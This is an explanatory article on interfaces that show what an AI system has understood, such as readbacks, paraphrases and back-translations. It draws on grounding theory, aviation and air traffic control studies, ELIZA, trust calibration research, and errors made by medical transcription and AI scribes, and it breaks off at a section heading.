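# Interfaces that report what an AI system has understood: feedback design and misplaced trust

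## What it means for a machine to report what it has understood

A machine that takes instructions or senses its surroundings has to turn a signal into something it can act on, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Many products therefore show people the result. Such a message or display is a report of understanding, which tells them what the system takes its input to be or mean.

An AI system can report what it has understood in several ways. A voice assistant that answers "alarm at 6:30" gives a readback, which repeats the words or values it received. A chatbot that restates a request in other words gives a paraphrase. A translation program can offer a back-translation, which puts its output back into the original language so that the writer can check it. Some cars have a screen that shows the vehicles and pedestrians they have detected. AI agents, which use tools to carry out several steps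 for a user, can show a plan preview that lists the intended steps before they start.

The person who reads the report then decides whether to let the machine carry on. A good report helps them catch a mistake, but if the report is bad, or they only skim it, they may wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

### One request, taken apart

On Monday 5 October someone tells a calendar assistant, "Move my three o'clock with Dana to next Thursday."

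The *input* is the sound that reaches the microphone. The *interpretation* is the meaning the system assigns to that sound and acts on. Here it might be a calendar entry titled "Budget review", a new date of 8 October, the same 15:00 start and a notice to everyone on the invitation. Most of those details are not in the spoken sentence. The *report* is a line on the screen, "Moving your three o'clock with Dana to next Thursday". The *action* is the changed entry and the emails that go out.

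Suppose the speaker meant 15 October. The interpretation is then a misreading, because it differs from what the person meant or, in the case of a car's sensors, from what is in the world. Yet the microphone picked up every word, the software recognised them all, and the report repeats them accurately. The speaker therefore agrees with the report, and the meeting is booked a week early. A report that included "Thursday 8 October, 15:00" would have revealed the error at once.

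A report can also fail less visibly, by showing what the speaker wanted while the system acts on something else. Software might compose the on-screen text in one step and work out the calendar date in another, so that the screen shows 15 October while the calendar receives 8 October. Fidelity is how closely a report matches the interpretation the system acts on. This report has low fidelity, but the speaker will approve it because it shows the date they wanted.

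Here, "understood" does not imply that the machine has a mind. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan (1998) similarly reserved the term "common ground" for humans, who can be mutually aware of what they share, and used "shared context" when one partner is a computer.

Explanations and confidence scores resemble reports of understanding but do a different job. An explanation gives the reasons for an output, for example "15:00 because both of you are free then", but it assumes an interpretation of the request that it may never state. A confidence score estimates how likely the system is to be right, but 92 per cent is no help to a speaker who does not know that the figure refers to 8 October. All three count as transparency, meaning information about a system's state, reasoning or expected results given in addition to its output, but only the report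 lets people compare the machine's version of the request with their own. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) cites earlier research in which the benefit of an explanation depended largely on whether it let people verify the output. A report of understanding starts with an advantage here, because the speaker is best placed to know which Thursday they meant.

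### Grounding: how speakers establish that they understand each other

People face the same problem with one another, and psychologists of language have described how they deal with it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan confirms. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan uttered a question at the outset but did not succeed in asking it until both of them believed that Barbara had understood.

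Grounding is the joint process by which people reach that belief. Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the partner gives evidence of having understood it. After the presentation, the partner may believe she is in one of four states: she didn't notice an utterance, she noticed it but didn't hear it correctly, she heard it correctly but didn't understand it, or she understood what the speaker meant. Different parts of one sentence can leave her in different states. Barbara apparently had trouble with only the last phrase of Alan's question, so she asked about that phrase alone.

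People in conversation work at understanding each other only until they believe the meaning has come across "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and that criterion is stricter when the stakes are higher. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number the operator had given them more than 70 per cent of the time, whereas in casual talk an "uh huh" is enough. Clark and Brennan explain the difference with a principle of least collaborative effort, under which people try to keep down their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it.

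Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood: an acknowledgment, continued attention, or a next turn that fits. Speakers who assumed success unless the other person showed signs of confusion would, they argue, often do so with little justification. The next turn is the most informative kind of evidence because it can also reveal a mistake the listener hasn't noticed. When Groucho Marx tells Chico "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico is unaware of the misunderstanding, but his reply reveals it to Groucho.

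Brennan applies this to computers with the example of a man who wants to copy two files into a directory named "public". He types the two commands, and each time the system returns a bare prompt. He has forgotten to create the directory, so the system writes the first file to a file named "public" and then overwrites it with the second. No error message appears, because both commands were legal. When software misreads a request, it typically completes every step normally, and only the user could notice that the result is wrong. Error messages therefore cannot replace a report of understanding, since they cover only the failures the system can detect. Brennan notes that a request for confirmation such as "Overwrite file: public?" would contain two clues, the words "overwrite" and "file", provided the user does not automatically answer yes. She also notes that users of such systems learned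 to list the directory after copying or deleting something, to check the result themselves.

The theory describes what people do, based mostly on recorded English conversations, and Brennan's chapter relies on examples. Neither shows that a machine that imitates the acceptance phase will leave fewer errors uncorrected; testing that would require experiments with such machines.

### Norman on missing feedback

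An early version of the same argument came from aviation. By the late 1980s critics were blaming accidents on "overautomation". *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) argued that the automation itself was less to blame than the lack of feedback about what it was doing. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of what it could correct. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another incident an airliner at 35,000 feet was losing fuel from one side, and the autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel. The crew discovered the imbalance only after the second officer remarked on a puzzling fuel reading.

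Norman then asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. Norman supposes that the first officer would at some point have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the reason. For the captain, flying is equally automatic in both situations, but only the first officer provides a running commentary. Norman suggests that designers leave this commentary out partly because the automatic equipment works without it.

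Norman's evidence for this is thin, consisting of a few incidents and a thought experiment that he was still planning to run as a real one. One of his cases also counts against the talkative colleague. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the landing. The captain rarely answered callouts even when well, so the first officer could not tell from his silence that anything was wrong. The crash shows, as Norman argues, that feedback can fail without automation, but it also shows that having a human at the controls does not guarantee feedback. Norman's answer is that a crew who followed proper callout procedures would have discovered the problem.

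Norman's observation that the information was available in all three cases has proved more useful for designing reports. The control wheel, for example, moved in full view of the crew. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer had read the accident report but also failed to notice the wheel. A signal therefore helps only if someone notices it. Norman doesn't think adding more signals solves the problem, because a cockpit full of alarms irritates as much as it informs. He says that nobody yet knew how to give feedback as naturally as crew members talk to each other.

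### ELIZA: restating a sentence without understanding it

Feedback can also be prominent and fluent without conveying anything about what the system has understood. The standard demonstration is ELIZA, a program that Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in *ELIZA* (1966). It replied to a user's typed sentences in the manner of a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words.

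The program scans the sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. A decomposition rule attached to that keyword splits the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from them. For example, a rule that looks for "you" followed later by "me" splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule drops the first part, swaps the pronouns and puts a stock phrase in front, which produces "What makes you think I hate you". The rules would handle any other verb in place of "hate" the same way. Weizenbaum compares the procedure to a foreigner with a good ear who has caught only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and who replies, to seem sympathetic, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

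In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". From a person, this reply would be strong evidence of understanding, since anyone who can rephrase a sentence this way can normally also follow it. ELIZA produced it with a substitution table, and the user supplied the impression of understanding. Weizenbaum observes that if a psychiatrist responds to news of a long boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has some purpose and so continues to feel heard.

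The same trick works on the calendar request, since a program with no access to any calendar could print "You want me to move your three o'clock with Dana to next Thursday". Details that the report adds to the input, such as the entry's title, the date, and the names on the invitation, would count as evidence of understanding. A large language model does far more with a sentence than ELIZA did, but its paraphrase has the same weakness wherever it repeats the person's ambiguous words.

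A report does not have to prove full understanding. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. This is close to Clark and Brennan's criterion. To schedule a meeting, for example, a system needs to understand which week the user means.

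### Trust, reliance and calibration

What people do with a report depends partly on how much they trust the system behind it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the usual definitions of trust and reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of depending on the system. Lee and See separate the two because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

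Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. Someone may rightly trust a calendar assistant with clock times but not with surnames, so a single overall level of trust would serve that person badly. They call the resulting failures of behaviour misuse and disuse, terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

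For a single decision, calibrated reliance means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output or report, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define overtrust so that it can be observed. They compare the probability that the machine succeeds at a task with the probability that the person would succeed by hand. A person overtrusts the machine when they believe it is more likely to succeed than they are, but it is actually less likely. Their decision to hand over the task shows this belief, which can then be checked against the two success rates.

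Asking people whether their trust is well placed does not establish whether it is. In Rehman's survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, those who trusted their chosen system more also tended to report that their trust matched the system's performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63). Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed, and warns that users' trust may not match performance even when they believe it does.

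Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. It is often accompanied by complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants.

### A small model of uncorrected misreadings

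A short calculation can approximate how much a report helps. It is a simplification made for this discussion and does not come from any of the works cited. Its values are invented for illustration.

Let *e* be the chance that the system misreads a request, *r* the chance that the report shows the misreading, and *d* the chance that the person notices a misreading the report shows. The report then leads to the correction of a misreading with probability *rd*, and the share of requests that stay misread is *e*(1 − *rd*).

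If *e* = 0.10, *r* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, the system misreads 10 of 100 requests. The report shows 8 of those misreadings, and the person notices 4. The other 6 go unnoticed, 2 because the report didn't show them and 4 because the person overlooked them in the report.

Without a report, though, people usually check the result themselves. They open the calendar afterwards, or list the directory as Brennan's computer users did. Suppose the chance *c* that such a check catches a misreading is one half.

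| What the person uses | Share left misread | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither report nor check | *e* | 10 |
| Report only | *e*(1 − *rd*) | 6 |
| Own check only | *e*(1 − *c*) | 5 |
| Both, independently | *e*(1 − *rd*)(1 − *c*) | 3 |

If a person reads the report and also checks the calendar, the number of misread requests that go uncaught falls from 5 to 3. If they read the report instead of checking the calendar, the number rises from 5 to 6, even though the report is accurate four times out of five and the person catches half of the misreadings it shows. A report does harm when it replaces a check that catches a larger share of misreadings than the person catches by reading the report, which is 40% in this example.

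Most people will probably do something in between and check less carefully than before. If *c′* is the share of misreadings this weaker check catches, the report still helps as long as (1 − *rd*)(1 − *c′*) is smaller than 1 − *c*. With the numbers above, this means the weaker check must catch more than one misreading in six. The person can therefore check much less carefully before the report does more harm than good, but can't stop checking altogether.

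The calculation makes assumptions that real systems will not fully meet. It treats every misreading as equally serious and assumes that the person corrects each one they notice without introducing a new error. It leaves out false alarms, in which someone "corrects" an interpretation that was right. It also treats catching an error after the system has acted as equal to catching it beforehand. This overstates the value of the person's own check, since Dana already has the email by the time the speaker opens the calendar.

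The most doubtful assumption is that the report and the check catch misreadings independently. Someone who has just read "next Thursday" and approved it may check the calendar with that approval in mind and miss the error again. If the check would have caught every misreading the report reveals, the report adds nothing and 5 misread requests remain, but if the two never catch the same misreading, only 1 remains. The figure of 3 lies between these extremes.

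*r* and *d* also have different causes, so improving one may not change the other. A report that omits the date, reuses an ambiguous phrase or departs from what the system acts on lowers *r*. A report that is long, routine or easy to approve without checking lowers *d*. Okamura and Yamada's experiment suggests how low *d* can be, although it displayed a system's reliability rather than its interpretation. The 116 participants inspected images of roads for potholes, either by eye or by relying on a simulated drone, whose success rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent in bad weather. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. Participants who overtrusted the drone did not change their behaviour when they had only this indicator, but brief warning cues, shown only when someone was overtrusting, did change people's choices.

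ELIZA is the extreme case. Its restatements reveal no interpretation, so *r* is zero, and reading them closely makes no difference. The share left misread is *e*(1 − *c′*), and every check that a user drops because the reply sounded right adds to the errors.

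## Stages of misreading, and repeating the words back

A system's report of what it understood reveals a misreading only if it shows the step at which the system went wrong. In *Interaction and Feedback in a Spoken Language System* (1995), Brennan and Hulteen divided a system's handling of a spoken command into a series of states, so that designers could choose a suitable message for each one. The series resembles Clark and Brennan's four states of a listener, but it also covers what the system does next.

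### From not attending to having acted

The model has eight states. The system starts out not attending, then attends, hears, parses, interprets, intends, acts and reports. These verbs are shorthand for processing steps. Hearing means that the speech recogniser has produced a string of words, and parsing means that the software has worked out how the words fit together. Interpreting means linking the words to particular things, such as a calendar entry and a date, and intending means choosing an operation to perform.

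The calendar request can fail at any of these steps. In the table, the speaker again says "Move my three o'clock with Dana to next Thursday" on Monday 5 October and means the 15th. The failures and messages are illustrations and do not come from Brennan and Hulteen.

| State | Possible failure | Message that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Not attending | The microphone is off | A light that shows whether the microphone is on |
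| Attending | Recording starts late and misses "Move my" | A tone when recording starts |
| Hearing | "Dana" becomes "Donna" | "Three o'clock with Donna" |
| Parsing | The software attaches "with Dana" to the new date, as if she were a new guest | "Move your three o'clock and invite Dana" |
| Interpreting | "Next Thursday" becomes 8 October | "Thursday 8 October, 15:00" |
| Intending | The software chooses to copy the meeting instead of moving it | "Add a second meeting on 15 October and keep today's" |
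| Acting | The calendar server rejects the change | "Not saved. Today's meeting is unchanged" |
| Reporting | The screen shows "Done" although the server rejected the change | The entry itself, reloaded from the calendar |

Silence can mean that the microphone is off and the system has received nothing, or that the reply is slow, so the speaker needs a permanent sign to tell the two apart. The failure at the intending state is easier to overlook. The software has the right meeting and date but the wrong operation, and a speaker who was shown only the meeting and date would approve an operation they did not want.

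Success at a late stage normally implies success at the earlier ones. If the assistant shows the entry "Budget review, Dana" on Thursday 15 October at 15:00, the speaker can infer that it picked up the sound, recognised the name and settled on the intended date, because it could hardly have reached that entry otherwise. *Using Language* (Clark, 1996) calls this downward evidence. One message about the result can therefore replace several about the steps.

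However, a correct result at one state does not imply a correct result at the next. Each state adds something to the output of the one before, as when the software adds a date to "next Thursday", and the addition can be wrong even if everything before it was right.

Even downward evidence has limits. An assistant that recorded "Donna" might still move the right meeting if the speaker had only one meeting at three o'clock. A bare "Done" reports success at a late state but gives the speaker no detail to check. The most informative evidence also arrives last, when the emails may already have gone out, so designers have to decide when the system should ask before acting.

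### Correct digits in the wrong mode

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon as Air Inter flight 148 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft had been descending at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the roughly 800 the approach called for. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how a pilot could have commanded that descent while looking at the digits he had meant to enter.

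The A320's autopilot accepted a descent command in two modes, either as a vertical speed in feet per minute or as a flight-path angle in degrees. The pilot set both values with the same knob and read them in the same window. Because the window gave vertical speed in hundreds, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" and an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees when he briefed the approach, according to *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. If he then dialled in those digits while the autopilot was still in vertical-speed mode, the window repeated them accurately and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. In Brennan and Hulteen's terms, this would be a failure of interpretation rather than of hearing.

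The Commission of Investigation could not determine with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. It judged it "quite probable" that the crew either confused the modes or entered the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control panel malfunctioned. The Commission's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) describe confusion between the two modes as probable. According to the FAA summary, the investigation rated the error "highly probable", which is stronger than either wording. The Commission also could not establish whether the layout of the controls would have been enough to cause such an error.

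The Commission was firmer about the display, where the digits were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. It judged that a pilot who had confused 33 with 3.3 would find the mistake almost impossible to detect from the value alone. Pilots learned to set a value on the control panel and then verify it on the main flight display. That display repeated the selected heading, altitude and speed but omitted the selected vertical speed or angle, so pilots could not verify the one value that mattered here. It showed the active mode and drew a box around it for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot had to look almost straight at the letters to read them.

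Evidence from a later state was also available. The instruments showed the rate of descent, the nose was unusually low and the speed was rising. About 28 seconds before impact, the captain began extending the airbrakes, which dealt with the speed but not its cause. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The Commission also blamed them for communicating little and not cross-checking, and blamed the lack of a ground proximity warning system, which Air Inter had not fitted.

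The Commission recommended that the main display show the selected value and that the control panel express it in unambiguous units. The FAA notes that the redesigned panel shows "-3300" for the vertical speed. A pilot who wants 3.3 degrees now sees four digits instead of two, even if he ignores the letters.

### How often a readback fails in air traffic control

The best measurements of readback also come from aviation, although both parties are people. A controller gives an instruction by radio, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for differences and corrects any that matter. The pilot is in the machine's position, because he has received the instruction and will act on it. A wrong repetition is called a readback error, and a controller who lets it pass makes a hearback error.

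In *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight American facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Controllers issued 9,409 substantive instructions. Pilots made 81 readback errors, fewer than one per hundred instructions, but controllers failed to correct 32 of them, or 40 per cent. Controllers missed 16 of the 29 errors in headings and 5 of the 10 in speeds, compared with 3 of 14 in altitudes and 5 of 21 in radio frequencies. The researchers suggest that controllers may notice wrong altitudes and frequencies more often because they routinely assign the same ones. With so few errors of each kind, the differences are only approximate.

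Some misses are easy to understand. One controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 310 and slow to 210. The pilot read back 310 as the speed and 210 as the heading, and the controller did not react. The readback contained both numbers, and both ended in "ten", so anyone listening for familiar digits would have heard them.

Longer instructions produced more errors. Pilots got 0.7 per cent of readbacks wrong when the instruction contained one piece of information and 3.6 per cent when it contained five, although the rate fell for the longest messages. Instructions with four or more pieces accounted for 26 per cent of the readbacks and 51 per cent of the errors. Cardosi and her co-authors point out that approach instructions, though often long, are easier to remember because they are predictable. But expecting the usual sequence also causes mistakes when the controller departs from it.

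In the small model of uncorrected misreadings, *r* is the chance that the report shows a misreading, and *d* is the chance that a person notices a misreading that the report shows. These recordings give an estimate of about 0.6 for *d*, but *r* remains unknown. Pilots gave a full readback to only 60 per cent of instructions and a partial one to another 26 per cent. The rest got a "roger", some other reply or nothing. A pilot who says "roger" may have misheard the heading, and the tape would not show it.

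The measured rate of pilot error depends heavily on what counts as an error. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, analysed 51 hours of recordings made in 2006 at centres that control aircraft between airports. They classed about 71 per cent of pilots' responses as faulty. Nearly all of those were omissions, and only 4.0 per cent of all responses contained a substituted or transposed item. The 4.0 per cent figure is still several times the rate in the earlier recordings, but the two teams divided messages differently and studied different kinds of airspace, so the comparison does not show that pilots became less careful.

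The rate at which controllers miss errors is also unsettled. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a later study of approach control that put the readback error rate at 6 per cent and found that controllers left 92 per cent of the errors uncorrected. The discrepancy may come from the counting method. Controllers often accept a readback that a strict transcript comparison would mark as wrong. In one exchange at Kennedy airport in New York, for example, the pilot left out the direction of a turn, and the controller didn't object, possibly because the route allowed no sensible alternative. An analyst who counts every such difference as an error will find that controllers miss most errors.

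A missed error seldom leads to an accident. Chen and colleagues estimate that there is one runway incursion (an aircraft entering a runway without permission) for about every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines error rates from one set of studies with incident counts from another. One reason the rate is so low is that some pilots misspeak and then do the right thing. Others read back correctly and then make a mistake. In the recordings that Cardosi and colleagues studied, a pilot read back a radio frequency correctly, dialled the wrong one and had to ask for it again. His readback was good evidence that he had heard the controller, but he made his mistake afterwards.

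### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for train times, adapted the same loop for machines. They distinguish two forms of readback. An explicit confirmation is a separate question, such as "Do you want to leave from Turin?" An implicit confirmation includes what the system understood in the next question, such as "What time do you want to leave from Turin?" If Turin is correct, the caller just names a time, and the dialogue is one exchange shorter.

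Danieli and Gerbino compared implicit and explicit confirmation in *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* (1995), using versions of an Italian train enquiry service. Implicit confirmation made dialogues about half as long, but the version with explicit confirmation completed more transactions successfully and needed fewer repairs. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so the size of the trade-off will have changed, but each explicit question still adds a turn for the caller even when there is nothing to correct.

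Implicit confirmation makes mistakes awkward to correct. A caller who hears "What time do you want to leave from Trento?" but isn't leaving from there has to reject the question, explain the error and perhaps answer the question as well. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, studied callers who booked meeting rooms by telephone. When the system implicitly confirmed a wrong value, callers tried to correct it only about half the time. When it asked explicitly about a wrong value, they rarely answered yes. Some of the uncorrected values may not have mattered to the caller, but silence after an implicit confirmation is still weak evidence that the value was right. A system that treats silence as consent will store many of its own errors as confirmed facts.

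A machine can also confirm what it has understood by starting to act. Hough and Schlangen (2016), in *Investigating Fluidity for Human-Robot Interaction with Real-time, Real-world Grounding Strategies*, built a robot arm that picks up puzzle pieces and puts them in boxes on spoken instruction. It cannot speak, so its movements are the only report of what it has understood. Under the most cautious strategy, the robot waits for the whole instruction, carries the piece to the box and holds it there until the person says "right". If there are two red crosses and it has taken the wrong one, it has to return that piece before it can fetch the other. Under the most fluid strategy, it starts to move while the person is still talking and can abandon the movement as soon as the person objects.

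The robot starts moving once its estimate for the most likely piece exceeds its estimate for the second most likely by a set margin. A smaller margin makes the robot quicker but more likely to set off towards the wrong piece. Its speech recogniser got about 20 per cent of the words wrong in this setting, so the robot had many chances to make this mistake.

People who used the robot in simple situations had the impression that a more fluid version understood their speech better. A robot that responds sooner usefully exposes its misreadings sooner, but it also looks more competent, whether or not it has interpreted more of the instructions correctly. Someone impressed by the speed may watch the next movement less closely.

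### Medical dictation and AI scribes

In medicine, the readback can be a whole page long. A doctor dictates a note, speech recognition software turns it into text, and the doctor reads the text before signing it. Everything the software recorded is visible, so *r* should be high for misheard words, but a busy doctor may not check several hundred words carefully.

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tracked the errors in 217 notes from 2016 at each stage of correction. The software's text contained 7.4 errors per hundred words. A professional transcriptionist's edits reduced this to 0.4, and the doctor's review before signing reduced it to 0.3. Of the signed notes, 42 per cent still contained at least one error.

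The two reviewers had different tasks. A transcriptionist can compare the text with the recording, whereas a doctor usually compares it with memory. The doctor also received a cleaner text, in which the remaining errors were presumably harder to spot. The study still gives a reason not to rely on the doctor's signature as the main safeguard. The recogniser's error rate is out of date, since current systems make far fewer mistakes on clear speech.

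Older speech recognisers usually erred by turning a sound into the wrong word, but newer systems that generate text can also add sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's Whisper in 2023 on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences with no counterpart in the audio. An invented sentence can be grammatical and fit the subject, so it lacks the oddness that helps a reader notice a misheard word.

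AI scribes record a consultation and use a large language model to draft the clinical note. The model selects and rewords what the doctor and patient said, so the draft is partly a readback and partly a paraphrase. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured the errors this introduces. Doctors compared 450 model-written notes with the consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. They judged that 1.47 per cent of the 12,999 sentences in the notes were invented and that 3.45 per cent of the transcript sentences had been wrongly left out.

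Those percentages have different denominators, so the raw counts are more informative. The notes contained 191 inventions and 1,712 omissions. The doctors rated 44 per cent of the inventions but only 17 per cent of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Even so, there were 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions. A doctor who reads the draft attentively may notice a symptom the patient never mentioned, but can catch an omitted allergy only by remembering it from the consultation.

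The experiments tested many versions of the instructions to the model, so the rates do not describe any particular product. They also describe drafts before the treating doctor's review. The nearest evidence on that review comes from AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, gave 20 primary care doctors a set of drafts in a simulated message system, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and more than a third of them sent a given faulty draft unedited.

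Doctors who check a scribe's notes may do better than the study found because they attended the consultation, or worse if they are at the end of a day with thirty such notes. The study was small and its errors were introduced deliberately, but it does not support the assumption that a doctor's approval makes an unreliable draft reliable.

### Which misreadings a readback can expose

A readback can expose a misreading that changes the words or values. "Donna" for "Dana", Trento for Turin and a heading of 210 for 310 all appear in the repetition, and the speaker knows what they should have been. A readback can also catch the speaker's own slip, since someone who hears "Thursday" may realize they meant Tuesday. The remaining risk in these cases is inattention. The aviation and medical figures suggest that this risk is large, with controllers missing two errors in five while listening for them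 as part of their job.

A readback cannot expose a misreading that leaves the words intact, as with "next Thursday" or the 33 that looks right to someone thinking of 3.3 degrees. Closer attention does not help, because the speaker is comparing two identical phrases. A readback also cannot show later errors, such as a misdialled frequency or a change that the calendar server rejects. A missing item is easy to notice in a two-item instruction but nearly invisible in a longer text such as a clinical note.

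Designers can make some hidden misreadings visible by repeating a value in the form the system will act on. "Thursday 8 October" and "-3300" are still short readbacks of what a person entered, but the first also shows the date the machine supplied, and the second the unit. This works when the interpretation consists of a few values. If the machine has to work out what someone wants from a long or loosely worded request, no single value contains the part it might have got wrong, so it has to state its interpretation in different words.

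## Restating the meaning: paraphrase, back-translation and descriptions of generated code

A paraphrase can change some words and still repeat the ambiguous ones. If the calendar assistant answers, "You'd like to reschedule your 3 pm meeting with Dana for next Thursday", the speaker still can't tell which Thursday it will be. "Budget review will now be in three days" would alert a speaker who meant 15 October to the mistake, but the software can only write that answer once it has the new date.

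Designers therefore have to generate the paraphrase from the system's interpretation, not the user's request. This is easiest when the interpretation is text, such as a Spanish translation or a database query. The user can't read that text, but software can convert it back into the user's language. The result describes what the recipient will read or what the computer will run. However, the conversion can also introduce errors, and the user sees only the combined result of both steps.

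### How a return translation hides an error or adds one

Someone who has a program translate their English message into Spanish can ask for a back-translation and compare the two English texts. Suppose the message is "Dana forgot her light jacket", and the writer means a thin jacket. Spanish has different words for light in weight ("ligera") and light in colour ("clara"), but its word "su" can mean either "his" or "her".

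| Spanish text | English that comes back | Effect on the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Dana olvidó su chaqueta ligera (correct) | Dana forgot her light jacket | Rightly reassured |
| Dana olvidó su chaqueta ligera (correct) | Dana forgot his light jacket | Alarmed by an error that is not in the Spanish |
| Dana olvidó su chaqueta clara (wrong) | Dana forgot her light-coloured jacket | Rightly alarmed |
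| Dana olvidó su chaqueta clara (wrong) | Dana forgot her light jacket | Reassured about a wrong translation |

Even if a sentence about a "light jacket" comes back unchanged, the Spanish may describe a thin jacket or a pale one. The risk is greatest with words that are ambiguous in the writer's own language, because both meanings translate back to the same English word. In the small model of uncorrected misreadings, a hidden error lowers *r*, the chance that the report shows the misreading. A false alarm may lead the writer to discard a good translation or rewrite a sentence that needed no change.

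Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, note that translation researchers have criticised back-translation for both faults. People still use it routinely, perhaps because many translation programs let them reverse the direction with one click.

### More confidence, much the same translation

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, studied how back-translation affects people writing a message with machine translation (MT). They recruited 52 English speakers to produce text in Czech or Estonian. Each task showed a web form containing an English message, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants typed the message in their own words, watched the translation appear and could reword the English until they were satisfied. They then rated their confidence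 in the translation from 1 to 5.

The software randomly switched three aids on or off for each task. One was back-translation, another marked words that the program had probably mistranslated, and the third suggested other ways to phrase the English. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations from 2,486 completed tasks.

On five-point scales, average confidence was 3.61 without any aid and 4.15 with back-translation alone, while overall quality was 4.17 and 4.24, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 3.61 may be wrong. The published results list identical averages on all six measures for tasks with no aid and tasks with only suggested phrasings, but mark the two confidence scores as significantly different, so one row is probably a misprint. The main finding still holds, because Zouhar and colleagues also compared all the tasks with and without back-translation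 and found a significant difference in confidence of about 0.6 points.

Across all tasks, confidence was also only weakly correlated with quality (0.14, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship).

Judging from the logs, a user who spots a problem may fail to improve the message because the rewording strays from the original meaning. In about three tasks out of ten, the logs contained a complete draft that the participant had abandoned. When participants had back-translation alone, their final English was translated more accurately than the draft had been, by 0.33 points, but it was 0.24 points less faithful to the message on the form. Measured against that message, the final translation was only 0.10 points better than the draft's, too little to distinguish from chance. Some of the 0.24-point loss may not be real, since the raters may have marked down harmless rewordings.

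Rewording the source text improved some translations and made others worse. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the program translated "English" as the Czech word for an Englishman. Adding the word "language" fixed it. Another participant replaced "if my ID has expired" with "if my ID is out of date", and the program switched from an acceptable Czech verb to one that means "became obsolete".

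### Doctors deciding what to hand to a patient

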